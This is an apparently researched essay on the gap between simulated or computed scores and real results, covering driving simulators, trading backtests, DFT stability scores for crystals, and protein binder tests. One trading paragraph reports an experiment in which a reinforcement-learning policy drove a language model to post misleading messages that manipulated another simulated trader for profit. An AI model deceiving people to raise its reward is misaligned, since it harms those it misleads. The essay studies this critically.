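The researchers then examined how the road users moved. Average speed had dropped to 61% of the recorded speed in the early version, compared with 94.7% in the final version. In the early version, 75.9% of road users had stalled, meaning that they moved less than 10 centimeters per time step. But 65.1% had stalled in the final version too, presumably in large part because many recorded vehicles were parked or waiting, so the stall figure overstates the difference and the drop in speed is better evidence.

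The score penalized speed, so a stationary car avoided the penalty without any error in the simulator. Such traffic could still mislead someone who used it to test a self-driving car, because slow and stationary vehicles are easier to avoid than ones driving normally.

The score for staying on the road had a different problem, because it improved even though road users did not stay on the road any better. Steering improved this score, which compared each road user with others in the same scene, by 0.61. But a plain measure of leaving the road got slightly worse, by 0.12, and distance from the lane's center hardly changed. Lu's team recommends reading such scores together with direct checks on speed, stalling and road departures.

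### Agreement between simulation and the road

The most direct comparison is *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA. It reconstructed scenes from recordings of 138 drives through intersections and 75 around curves, then ran the same driving policy in each reconstruction. The correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9 for both the car's smallest distance to another vehicle and its average distance from the lane's center. For distance to other vehicles at intersections, it was 0.995.

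Luo's team didn't treat the simulated results as a substitute for road tests. They used them to improve an estimate of the policy's average performance on the road:

estimate = real average − β × (simulated average on the same drives − simulated average on many more)

If the simulator shows that the 138 drives were easier than usual, the formula adjusts the real average accordingly. A constant error in the simulator cancels out because it appears in both simulated averages. The weight β is larger when simulation and reality are more closely correlated. With 781 extra simulated scenes, 138 real drives through intersections gave as precise an estimate of the average distance as 807 real drives alone would have.

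The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because each simulated scene reconstructed the real drive it was compared with, and the same policy drove both times. The distance to the nearest car will be small at a crowded intersection and large at an empty one, both in the simulator and on the road. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the simulator would rank two policies correctly or be right about a new policy that drives differently.

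The result also may not hold for other machines or measures. Luo and colleagues tried the same method on a walking robot, comparing how much its speed differed from the commanded speed in simulation and in 200 real tests. The correlation was 0.07, so the simulated results were almost useless until the researchers trained another model to correct them.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checks a generative world model in a more limited way. When a driving policy received the model's images instead of real ones, its decision to go or stop was the same on 99.0% of frames, and the endpoints of its four-second plans typically moved by 15 centimeters. The recorded human path also passed all 90 test events in the simulator. These checks suggest that the images are good enough. They don't test how other drivers react, because the other road users followed their recordings, which are exactly right only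 when the car takes the human's path.

Many other comparisons are made entirely on a computer. One test that takes little compute measures how far a policy's planned path lies from the path a human took, without letting the policy drive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no correlation between this distance and the CARLA driving scores of seven methods. It also cites an earlier result in which a simple network that received only the car's speed and acceleration, with no information about the road, matched the best methods on such a test. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a better test that also takes little compute, and supports it by showing that the test's scores agree with those of another simulator, nuPlan.

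*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes real driving. Its metric weights a policy's errors on recorded data by how uncertain the policy was, and it predicted success on the road better than the alternatives. The paper warns that simulated evaluations don't always predict real-world results, partly because simulators simplify friction and momentum.

The field has little evidence about safety itself. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 34 of the 235 studies measured safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses, and that 23 reported no measurement at all. Their survey covers peer-reviewed research but not company reports, so it may miss some of the best comparisons. Headline figures can also mislead. *RAD-2* reports a 56% cut in collisions in simulation, but for its tests on a real vehicle it reports that the driving felt safer and smoother.

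### Deaths are too rare to measure quickly

The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. How far would a self-driving car have to drive without a death to show that its rate is no worse?

If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). To rule out a rate of r with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5%, so rn must be at least 3.0. For a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, that means driving 250 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 395 million miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than the average would take around 5 billion miles, because the two rates are close.

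The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. Companies update their software often, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a change may require new evidence. By the time a fleet has driven 250 million miles, much of that distance was driven with earlier versions of the software.

Waymo has passed this distance. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year, and found its cars involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count, but much weaker evidence about deaths. The 250-million-mile figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and the national death rate includes rural roads and other conditions that Waymo's cars seldom encounter.

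A low injury rate over hundreds of millions of miles can hide bad decisions in a situation that makes up a tiny share of those miles. The same report says that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says that no collisions or injuries resulted, then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time in 2026, but kept its cars running on city streets.

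A developer can simulate thousands of closures, or of pedestrians stepping out at night, to estimate how often a policy fails in each situation. To turn these estimates into a death rate, the developer also needs to know how often each situation occurs on real roads and whether the simulated failure rates are right. The simulated failure rates are hard to check. Even if all 138 intersection drives in NVIDIA's comparison had ended without a collision, that would only rule out collision rates above about 2% per intersection, and an acceptable rate is far lower. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers average performance and that rare, severe failures need separate testing.

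### When simulated tests count as evidence

Regulators accept simulated tests on conditions. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, requires a manufacturer that relies on simulation to show that its tools are credible. It divides credibility into five properties:

- capability, or what the tools can do and what risks come with using them
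- accuracy, or how well they reproduce measured data
- correctness, or how sound their data and algorithms are
- usability, or what training and experience their users need
- fitness for purpose, or how well they suit the system under test and the conditions it will drive in

The legal requirements reflect the engineers' distinction between verification and validation. The manufacturer has to document how it verified the software, how it validated the results against measurements, how uncertain those results are, and the limits within which the tools are valid.

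United Nations guidelines from the same period use nearly the same framework. They treat simulation as one source of evidence alongside track tests, drives on public roads, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring of cars already in use. UN bodies have since worked to turn the guidelines into a binding global regulation, and a working party approved a draft in January 2026.

Rules of this kind largely let the manufacturer choose the measures and thresholds, and the approval authority then judges the manufacturer's case. The manufacturer can check simulated braking distances against a test track. But to check how the simulator models the driver behind, it needs records of how people react when a self-driving car does something they didn't expect, and a replayed recording can't provide them.

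## Trading strategies judged on past market data

A backtest runs a trading strategy on recorded prices and adds up the profits and losses it would have made. One popular strategy is to own a stock whenever its average price over recent days is above its average over a longer period. A computer can test this rule on twenty years of prices in a moment, then try other averaging periods. The simulated profit can also serve as a reward. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that trade, describes Alpha-R1, a system in which a model chooses among predictive signals and receives the resulting portfolio's return as its reward.

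Like replayed traffic, a backtest records what other people did, but not how they would have reacted to the strategy being tested. Stock prices also follow no fixed laws, whereas the laws of motion stay the same while a robot learns to walk. Prices come from people and programs that study one another and change their methods, often because of what they found in the same records. Even if the prices in a backtest are perfectly accurate, the reward can be wrong, because the strategy's own trades would have changed those prices or because the pattern that made money won't return.

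### Trades that don't move the price

The simplest backtests let a strategy buy any quantity at the recorded price. Many add a flat fee, commonly 0.1% of the value traded, which is the same percentage for ten shares as for a million. In a real market, a large purchase raises the price. Traders soften this effect by splitting a large order into many small ones, but on average the price still moves by roughly

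price move ≈ Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

This is the square-root law. Daily volatility is the standard deviation of the stock's daily returns, and Y is a constant. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (Abbade and Costa, 2026) gives Y's usual range as 0.5 to 1.0.

If a stock has a volatility of 2% and Y is 1, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01, or 0.2%, and an order for 10% moves it by about 0.6%. Suppose a strategy correctly predicts a 0.3% rise and places the larger order. The first shares it buys cost less than the last, so if the price climbs along the square-root curve as the order fills, the average extra cost is two-thirds of the final move, or about 0.4%. That exceeds the predicted gain, and selling the shares will push the price back down.

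In a backtest that ignores this effect, the most profitable response to a correct prediction is to buy as much as possible. With the effect included, and ignoring the cost of selling, the most profitable order in this example is 2.25% of the day's volume, and the buyer's own impact still uses up two-thirds of the predicted gain.

The evidence for the law is strong. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) calls it arguably one of the most robust regularities found in markets in 30 years. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) describes evidence from many markets and kinds of trader, including 700,000 US stock orders that Citigroup executed. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) surveyed the whole Tokyo Stock Exchange and found that the exponent stayed close to one-half from stock to stock. According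 to *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021), however, the law holds only for orders that make up a small enough share of the volume and that traders fill neither very quickly nor very slowly. It also describes an average, and nobody could pick out the 0.2% effect of a single order on a stock that moves 2% on an ordinary day.

### The best of many backtests

Investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which compares its return with its risk:

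Sharpe ratio = (average excess return / standard deviation of excess returns) × √(periods per year)

Excess return is a strategy's return minus that of a safe asset, such as a government note. If a strategy's daily excess returns average 0.05% with a standard deviation of 1%, its annualized Sharpe ratio is (0.05 / 1) × √252, or about 0.8, because a year has about 252 trading days.

A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of 0, but an estimate from y years of data has a standard deviation of about 1/√y, however often the strategy trades. With one year of data, the standard deviation is about 1. A researcher who tries several versions of a strategy and keeps the best will therefore tend to keep a lucky one.

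Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how few versions of a strategy need to be tried before the best one looks good by chance. If ten versions with no skill are tested on one year of data, the best one has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57. With five years of data, 45 independent versions are enough to bring the best one's expected ratio to 1. A rule with only seven on-off settings has 128 versions, and over one year the best of them has an expected ratio above 2.6.

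They also searched for a monthly trading rule in 1,000 days of randomly generated prices. The rule specified which business day to trade on, how long to hold, when to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of 8,800 combinations traded on the 11th business day and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that didn't account for the search gave a less than 1% chance that the rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero. With real prices, it would have been easy to invent a reason why the 11th business day mattered.

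Testing the best-performing strategy on data held back from the search helps, but only if the researcher does it once. Someone who checks 20 strategies on the held-back data and reports the one that passes has repeated the selection on that data.

A lucky strategy can also lose money afterward. Suppose a price moves away from its usual level and later returns. The strategy with the best backtest will be one that happened to bet on the move away, and if it keeps making that bet, it will lose money as the price comes back. Bailey and colleagues show that in such markets, a higher Sharpe ratio in the backtest goes with a lower one later.

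The proposed corrections depend on knowing how many versions the researcher tried. Bailey and colleagues derive a minimum length for a backtest, below which luck alone should produce a given Sharpe ratio S. For N independent trials, it is less than

2 ln N / S² years

For 1,000 trials and a Sharpe ratio of 1, this upper limit is about 14 years. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) recommends another correction, the deflated Sharpe ratio, which also allows for returns that don't follow a bell curve. In simplified form, it compares a result with the best that chance would produce instead of with zero. A Sharpe ratio of 2.0 from the best of ten one-year backtests is two standard deviations above zero but only 0.4 above the 1.57 expected from luck. Harvey and Liu (2015) give a method for deciding how much to reduce any reported ratio.

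These corrections are hard to apply to reinforcement learning. Training evaluates a long series of related policies, and developers also vary the settings and random seeds, so it isn't clear what N should be. Ren and colleagues found no deflated Sharpe ratios in the studies of language-model traders that they reviewed.

### Traders who adapt

A pattern in prices can disappear once people trade on it. If a certain kind of news reliably raises a stock's price the next day, traders who know this will buy as soon as the news appears. Their buying raises the price immediately, so there is less to gain the next day.

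The square-root law gives a rough idea of how quickly this can happen. Suppose ten funds discover the same signal and each places an order for 1% of the day's volume. Each fund's backtest includes only its own impact and shows the price moving by 0.2%. If the law applies to their combined order, the price moves by 0.6%, which is enough to eliminate a predicted gain of 0.3%.

There is some evidence that AI trading strategies lose their advantage as more traders adopt them. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which a language model's reading of headlines predicted the next day's returns, but less well as the use of such models spread. In *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, a review of research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) report similar evidence that the early advantage of hedge funds that describe themselves as using AI can shrink as the technology becomes common.

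However, a strategy may stop working because the pattern behind it was only ever noise. Bailey and colleagues warn that people will blame competitors when this happens. Findings differ on how often published patterns are noise. Zhu and Cai cite one project in which most of 452 published patterns failed a conventional test of significance, and another that reproduced nearly all of 319. The projects used different definitions and methods, and a pattern that was real in old data could have faded since.

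### Models that remember the outcome

Hindsight can enter a backtest without any AI. Quantopian ran a website that let the public write and backtest trading strategies. The winner of its first contest explained on the company's forum, in a reply to Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, that the stocks came from web searches for lists such as "best performing stocks of 2013." The contest required a good backtest over that period. The strategy did well during the month-long contest and then performed badly.

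A language model can do the same without any search, because it may have read about the period during its training. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with 2,000 questions about prices and events from January 2022 to June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day. The models' average scores ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on how stocks had reacted to events.

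Li's team then tested five trading systems built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared six months of 2021 with six months of 2024, choosing periods with similar market gains (13.8% and 13.4%). The systems' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the later period. Some of the drop could be luck, because a Sharpe ratio estimated from six months has a standard deviation of about 1.4 and all five systems used the same model and stocks. Fading market patterns could explain some of it too. But a further test also suggests that the systems relied on memory. When the team removed news, replaced prices with random ones or changed other inputs, 69% to 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same.

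Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which a model that read company earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk, even when instructed not to use later knowledge. Another study hid company names and dates, but models worked them out from small clues. Hiding names can still be useful. In one test, GPT-3.5 predicted returns better from headlines without company names, even for a period covered by its training data, apparently because its general impression of a company interfered with how it interpreted the news.

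A more thorough remedy is to train a separate model for each year, using only text that existed by then. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained such models from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each, and confirmed that each model predicts text increasingly poorly after its cutoff date. Results from an earlier series, ChronoGPT-Instruct, suggest that memory accounts for only part of the apparent skill. According to Ren and colleagues, a strategy based on ChronoGPT-Instruct had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without a date limit, so at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was genuine. Such year-limited models are smaller and weaker than current ones, so they can't show how well a current model would have traded in 2015.

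Memory matters even more if the backtest supplies the reward. The model earns the same return whether it recalls an answer or reasons it out, and recall is more reliable on past data. In a related experiment, Li's team trained two small models to predict stocks from data for 2020 to 2022. The models' accuracy within that period rose from just over 50% to more than 70%, but on unseen data it fell by about a fifth.

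### How strategies did after their backtests

Wiecki and colleagues at Quantopian took 888 strategies written by the company's users and measured each on at least six months of market data from after the user had finished it. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variance in later performance. The more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the larger the gap between its backtested and later results.

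Noise in the later results partly explains why the relationship is so weak. Suppose that the strategies' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 1. Over six months, luck adds a standard deviation of 1.4, so even someone who knew every true ratio could explain only a third of the variance in the results. The observed 2.5% is still far below that. A machine-learning model that used many features of each backtest, such as volatility and the largest loss, explained 17%. The Quantopian researchers concluded that backtests remain useful for discarding ideas that clearly lose money and for catching programming errors, but that nobody should take a backtest's Sharpe ratio at face value.

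Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, examined 215 strategies that investment banks had sold to clients. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live periods 4.6 years. The median strategy lost 73% of its Sharpe ratio when it went live. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the median Sharpe ratios as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. Once live, only 18 of the 215 strategies did as well as in their backtests, and 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio. The Sharpe ratios of the most complex strategies fell by over 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest.

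Selection alone could explain a drop that large, but adaptation by other traders and less favorable markets probably contributed. Over 10.7 years, the standard deviation of a Sharpe ratio due to luck is about 0.3, so the drop of 0.89 is nearly three standard deviations. If the typical strategy's true ratio had been 0.31 all along, its bank would have had to pick it from about 300 independent versions. That is possible because banks also discard whole ideas before they sell anything.

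These studies used data from no later than 2016, before language models traded. Newer tests run language models on live data, so the models can't remember the outcomes. Ren and colleagues summarize several of these tests. In DeepFund, only one of nine models made money over 24 trading days, while the main US stock index fell by 6.9%. In Alpha Arena, six models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, and most made a loss. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), GPT-4.1 earned the best return on stocks but lost more than 30% on prediction markets, where people bet on events. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that the design of the trading system affected profits more than the choice of language model.

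These trials are too short to measure skill. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over 24 trading days has a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a skilled model could easily finish last. The trials also used models older than the best current ones.

Longer tests use past data, with precautions. A test called FINSABER covered more than 100 stocks over 20 years, while earlier studies had typically covered three to eight stocks over a few months. The reported advantages of language-model strategies largely disappeared in the larger test. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) disguised the stocks and dates in Chinese market data and separated each model's return into three parts: the market's overall movement, broad styles such as a preference for small companies, and the choice of individual stocks. The first two explained most of the returns. One model's choice of stocks added almost nothing, and the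 others' choices lost money.

Zhu and Cai conclude that no public evidence yet shows a general AI method producing lasting, risk-adjusted profits after costs, but they don't conclude that no such method exists. A firm with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret, so public evidence may well understate what AI can do in trading.

### Adding the missing reactions

The most direct way to fix a backtest that ignores market impact is to add a formula for it. Abbade and Costa trained five reinforcement learning algorithms to trade the 100 stocks in a US technology-heavy index, first with a flat fee of 0.1% and then with a cost that grew with the size of the order relative to the day's volume. Switching to the size-dependent cost cut the share of its portfolio that one untuned policy replaced each day from 19% to 1%, and its simulated daily trading cost from $200,000 to $8,000, while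 its total return fell only from 22% to 18%.

The change also affected which algorithm looked best. Tuned PPO's total return fell from 34% to 25%, while tuned TD3's rose from 24% to 30%. This ranking is weaker evidence than the drop in trading because the test period was about 19 months, over which a Sharpe ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.8. Some of that luck cancels when the policies are compared, since they all traded the same stocks. The cost formula was also an approximation. It made the price move in proportion to the order's size instead of its square root, and its only allowance for other traders' reactions was a price shift that faded over several days.

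Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, avoid choosing one impact formula. They train on recorded data but have the policy prepare for the worst of a set of possible markets:

maximize over policies, the minimum over u in U of V(π, u)

Here u is a change to the probabilities of the next price, U is the set of changes that the policy has to withstand, and V is the policy's value under u. Earlier methods typically made U symmetric, so it included markets in which buying a stock pushes its price down. Ma and Huang use a set shaped like an ellipse, which can lean toward higher prices after a purchase and lower ones after a sale. Unlike domain randomization, this method optimizes only for the worst case, so a set that is too large makes the policy too cautious to trade well. The ellipse only reduces that risk. The method beat the alternatives in tests with growing order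 sizes, but Ma and Huang simulated the orders' effect on prices in those tests too.

#### Generating the other traders

A generative market simulator replaces the recorded orders with new ones from a neural network. In *TradeFM* (Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues, 2026), researchers at JPMorgan trained such a network on billions of orders and cancellations for more than 9,000 US stocks. The network predicts the next order, and an ordinary program matches it with the waiting orders and updates the price. The network then predicts again from the updated market. If a policy adds a large purchase, the orders that follow can change, which is impossible in market replay.

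Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues checked the simulator by comparing its statistics with those of real markets. In both the simulated and real markets, returns had more extreme values than a bell curve, calm and turbulent periods each tended to persist, and one return was of almost no use in predicting the direction of the next. For returns over ten seconds, the largest gap between the simulated and real cumulative distributions was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for an older statistical model. The older model was better at reproducing the difference between buying and selling prices.

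Like the scores in Waymo's traffic contest, these checks measure resemblance to the recordings, not how the market would respond to an order that isn't in them. Each simulated run covered only 1,024 events, or two to five minutes of trading in a popular stock. The network also puts the largest 1% of order sizes into a single category, so it can't distinguish between the orders that move prices most. A useful further test would have a policy add orders of increasing size and check whether the price moves as the square-root law predicts. Kawawa-Beaudan's team says it has yet to show that the simulator is useful for training traders.

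### Real money as the reward

Live trading has no reality gap, because the reward is the actual profit. In *OOM-RL*, Liu and Chen (2026) describe 20 months of trading Chinese stocks with their own money, using software that language models had helped to write. They studied the losses, discussed them with the models and changed the strategy. Despite the "RL" in the title, the profits and losses didn't update any model's weights.

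The first strategy traded daily in the less heavily traded stocks of an index of 300 large companies. It had earned high returns in simulation, where it replaced its portfolio 67 times a year. Over its first 73 days of live trading, it earned an annualized 11% while the index earned 48%. Trading costs seem unlikely to explain the whole gap, although Liu and Chen say they wiped out the strategy's entire simulated advantage over the market. Each purchase or sale cost about 0.08%, so 67 replacements would cost about 5% a year, or 11% if each counts as both a sale and a purchase. Bad luck over so short a period, or a strategy that had fitted noise in past data, could account for the rest.

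After the researchers switched to weekly trading, the Sharpe ratio over the last 94 trading days was 2.06, but the gain that remained after adjusting for the market's movement was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). Over the whole 20 months, the account gained 30%, while a simple mix of cash, a stock index fund, bonds and gold gained 40%.

Showing that a good strategy works takes a long time. Distinguishing a true Sharpe ratio of 1 from zero with 95% confidence takes nearly four years, and a ratio of 0.5 takes more than 15. Reinforcement learning can need millions of trials, and a live trial can lose money. By the time the result is clear, other traders may have adapted.

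Trading costs are much quicker to measure than skill, because a trader can compare the price paid with the market price at the moment of the decision. The market has little time to move between the decision and the trade, so a few hundred trades can give a useful estimate. Developers could therefore use a limited number of live trades to correct a simulator's cost formula, much as engineers measure a robot's motors, and then train the policy in simulation.

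Real profit can also be the wrong thing to reward. Traders do make real profits by manipulating prices, although Liu and Chen argue that nobody can flatter or easily exploit a market. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in a simulated market where a reinforcement learning policy controlled a language model that posted on a social network. Another trader in the simulation bought and sold according to the mood of the posts. The policy learned to mislead that trader and raised its own profit by about 50%. A reward based only on profit would favor the same behavior in a live market.

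## New materials and proteins: computed scores and laboratory tests

A laboratory can often find out within weeks whether a proposed crystal forms or a designed protein works, whereas a trading strategy may take years to test. The laws of physics also don't change during the test, as a market can. But AI systems propose far more candidates than any laboratory can make, so researchers use a computed score to choose which ones to try. For crystals, the score usually comes from an approximate form of quantum mechanics, and for proteins, from neural networks trained on known structures.

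### How density functional theory scores a crystal

The energy of a crystal's electrons follows from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics. Nobody can solve it exactly for a typical crystal, because the solution depends on the positions of all the electrons at once. A hundred electrons have 300 coordinates, and even a crude grid with ten points per coordinate would have 10³⁰⁰ points.

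Density functional theory, or DFT, works instead with the electron density n, the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates. In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the density of the lowest-energy state is enough to determine its energy. Programs usually compute that energy as a sum of four terms:

E[n] = T[n] + E_nuclei[n] + E_repulsion[n] + E_xc[n]

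T is the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that do not interact but have the same density as the real ones. The next two terms are the energy from the atomic nuclei and the average repulsion between electrons. E_xc, the exchange-correlation energy, covers everything else, including the effect of electrons' tendency to stay apart. DFT would be exact with the exact formula for E_xc, but nobody knows it. PBE, a common approximation, estimates E_xc from the density at each point and how steeply it changes there.

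The program starts with a guess at the electron density, calculates how electrons would move in it, and gets a new density from the result. It repeats this until the density stops changing. It then shifts the atoms toward lower energy and repeats the calculation. The result is the energy of a perfect crystal at absolute zero.

To see whether the crystal would hold together, chemists first compare it with the pure elements:

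formation energy per atom = (energy of the crystal − energy of the same atoms as pure elements) / number of atoms

A negative formation energy means that the elements release energy when they combine. But to be stable, the crystal must also have an energy no higher than that of any mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition, since it could break down into those. The lowest energies that such mixtures can reach form the convex hull. A crystal above the hull could release energy by decomposing. A crystal on the hull counts as stable, and a new one whose energy lies below the existing hull becomes part of an updated hull.

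#### An error that reverses the verdict

Suppose an AI system proposes a compound ABO₃, where A and B are metals and O is oxygen. Its only competitors are the known oxides AO and BO₂, with formation energies of −3.000 and −3.200 electronvolts (eV) per atom. AO supplies two of the five atoms and BO₂ three, so the mixture has

(2 × −3.000 + 3 × −3.200) / 5 = −3.120 eV per atom

If DFT gives −3.135 eV per atom for ABO₃, the compound is 15 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom below the mixture, so the verifier classifies it as stable and rewards the AI system. If the true value is −3.110, ABO₃ is 10 meV per atom above the mixture and tends to break down. An error of 25 meV per atom, less than 1% of the formation energy, is enough to make an unstable compound look stable.

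Errors of that size are common. In *The Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD)*, Kirklin, Saal and colleagues (2015) found that computed and measured formation energies differ by 96 meV per atom on average. Measurements from different laboratories differed by 82 meV, so DFT isn't responsible for the whole difference. Much of the error also cancels when chemists compare similar compounds. In *Accuracy of density functional theory in predicting formation energies of ternary oxides from binary oxides and its implication on phase stability*, Hautier, Ong and colleagues (2012) found that errors in the energy of forming two-metal oxides from simpler oxides had a standard deviation of 24 meV.

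If errors of that size follow a bell curve, a compound that DFT places 15 meV below its competitors has about a 27% chance of being above them, if nothing else is known about it. The chance is higher for a compound picked out of millions for its low computed energy, because that selection favors compounds whose energy DFT underestimates.

Judging crystals by computed stability can also rule out ones that exist. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure but doesn't turn into graphite on any human timescale. Sun, Dacek and colleagues (2016), in *The thermodynamic scale of inorganic crystalline metastability*, found that about half of the known crystals they examined lie above the computed hull, by a median of 15 meV per atom. A reward for "stable" crystals would give nothing for most of these, although people have made them.

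### From predicted crystals to claimed syntheses

Google DeepMind used DFT as the verifier in GNoME, a search for new crystals described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023). A neural network estimated the energies of candidate structures, DFT checked the promising ones, and the researchers retrained the network on the results. By the end, more than 80% of the structures the network selected passed the DFT check. The search added about 381,000 crystals to the convex hull, compared with the 48,000 stable ones known before.

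The 80% figure measures how well a fast simulator predicted a slow one. Merchant's team also reported that other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals. These results confirm some predictions, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody counted the failed attempts. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

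The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tried to supply the missing experiments. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe how they chose 58 target compounds on or within 10 meV of the hull, using calculations from the Materials Project, a public database, and from Google DeepMind. Software trained on published papers proposed recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and measured the products. When a recipe gave too little of the target, the software used the result to propose another. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 of the 58 compounds in 17 days.

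#### How the A-Lab identified its products

The A-Lab relied on X-ray diffraction. Regularly spaced layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, so a crystal produces a characteristic pattern of peaks. The angles of the peaks depend on the distances between layers, and their heights on which atoms sit where. A neural network picked the compounds that might explain the measured pattern. Another program then adjusted their proportions and dimensions until a computed pattern matched the measured one, which is called Rietveld refinement. A synthesis counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product. Nobody had measured the targets before, so the software compared the products with patterns computed from the predicted structures.

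In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined each product and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged the automated refinement unreliable and thought that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials whose atoms are less orderly than those in the predicted materials.

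A DFT calculation normally gives each element its own fixed positions, which can make a disordered mixture look like a new compound. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, for example, have the same structure and mix freely, so a sample can contain magnesium and nickel scattered at random over the same positions. An ordered version would produce some extra peaks in the diffraction pattern, often faint ones. If these are missing, the pattern is evidence for the disordered material, but a program that has only the ordered version on its list can still match the strong peaks and report a success.

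Heat is one reason for the disorder, and a calculation at absolute zero leaves out its effect. When two elements share positions at random in equal amounts, the number of possible arrangements lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000°C this is 76 meV. If a quarter of the crystal's atoms are on shared positions, disorder lowers the free energy by 19 meV per atom, more than the margin by which ABO₃ was judged stable.

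Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the paper was meant to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do. He granted that a person could refine the diffraction data better than the software had, but maintained that the syntheses had succeeded. The two sides disagree partly over what counts as success. A robot that makes a powder with the right elements and roughly the right structure is useful, but the claim was that the compounds were new, and that depends on how their atoms are arranged. The critics have the better case on novelty, because a diffraction pattern that fits a known material equally well can't establish that a compound is new.

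#### Later searches

More recent projects show a similar drop from computed candidates to materials that have been made. *Material Discovery Bench*, from the start-up Discovered Materials, tests whether language models can find new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, for use in stacked computer chips. It uses DFT to verify the candidates. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found four passing materials per run, and the company lists a plausible route to making one of them. The six other models found 1.3 to 3.4 per run, none with a plausible route. The company is now trying to make the materials.

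*学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* (赵, 2026) describes ElementsClaw, an AI agent from Chinese universities and Alibaba that looks for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. It screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of graphics-processor time and flagged 68,000 as candidates. The researchers made four of these and confirmed that all four superconduct, at up to 6.5 degrees above absolute zero. An existing database had listed one of the four with the wrong structure. The laboratory tests are stronger evidence than the predictions alone, but four results can't establish what share of the 68,000 predictions is correct.

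### Designed proteins in the laboratory

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Drug developers often want a binder, a protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target such as a toxin or a receptor on a cell. One program proposes a shape for the binder and another chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. A third, a neural network such as AlphaFold 3, predicts how the binder and its target fit together. The score is the network's confidence in its prediction of the surface where they touch. It isn't a calculated energy, and there is no underlying equation that could be solved more accurately with a smaller time step.

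Laboratories usually test binding by fixing one protein to a sensor and washing the other over it. As molecules attach, they change how the sensor's surface reflects light. Language models now run the design programs, and three projects published in 2026 report how many of their designs bound.

| Project | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 15 assorted targets | 1,320 | 354 | 27% |
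| GPT-6.2, five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| Claude, five scorpion toxins | 211 | 17 | 8% |

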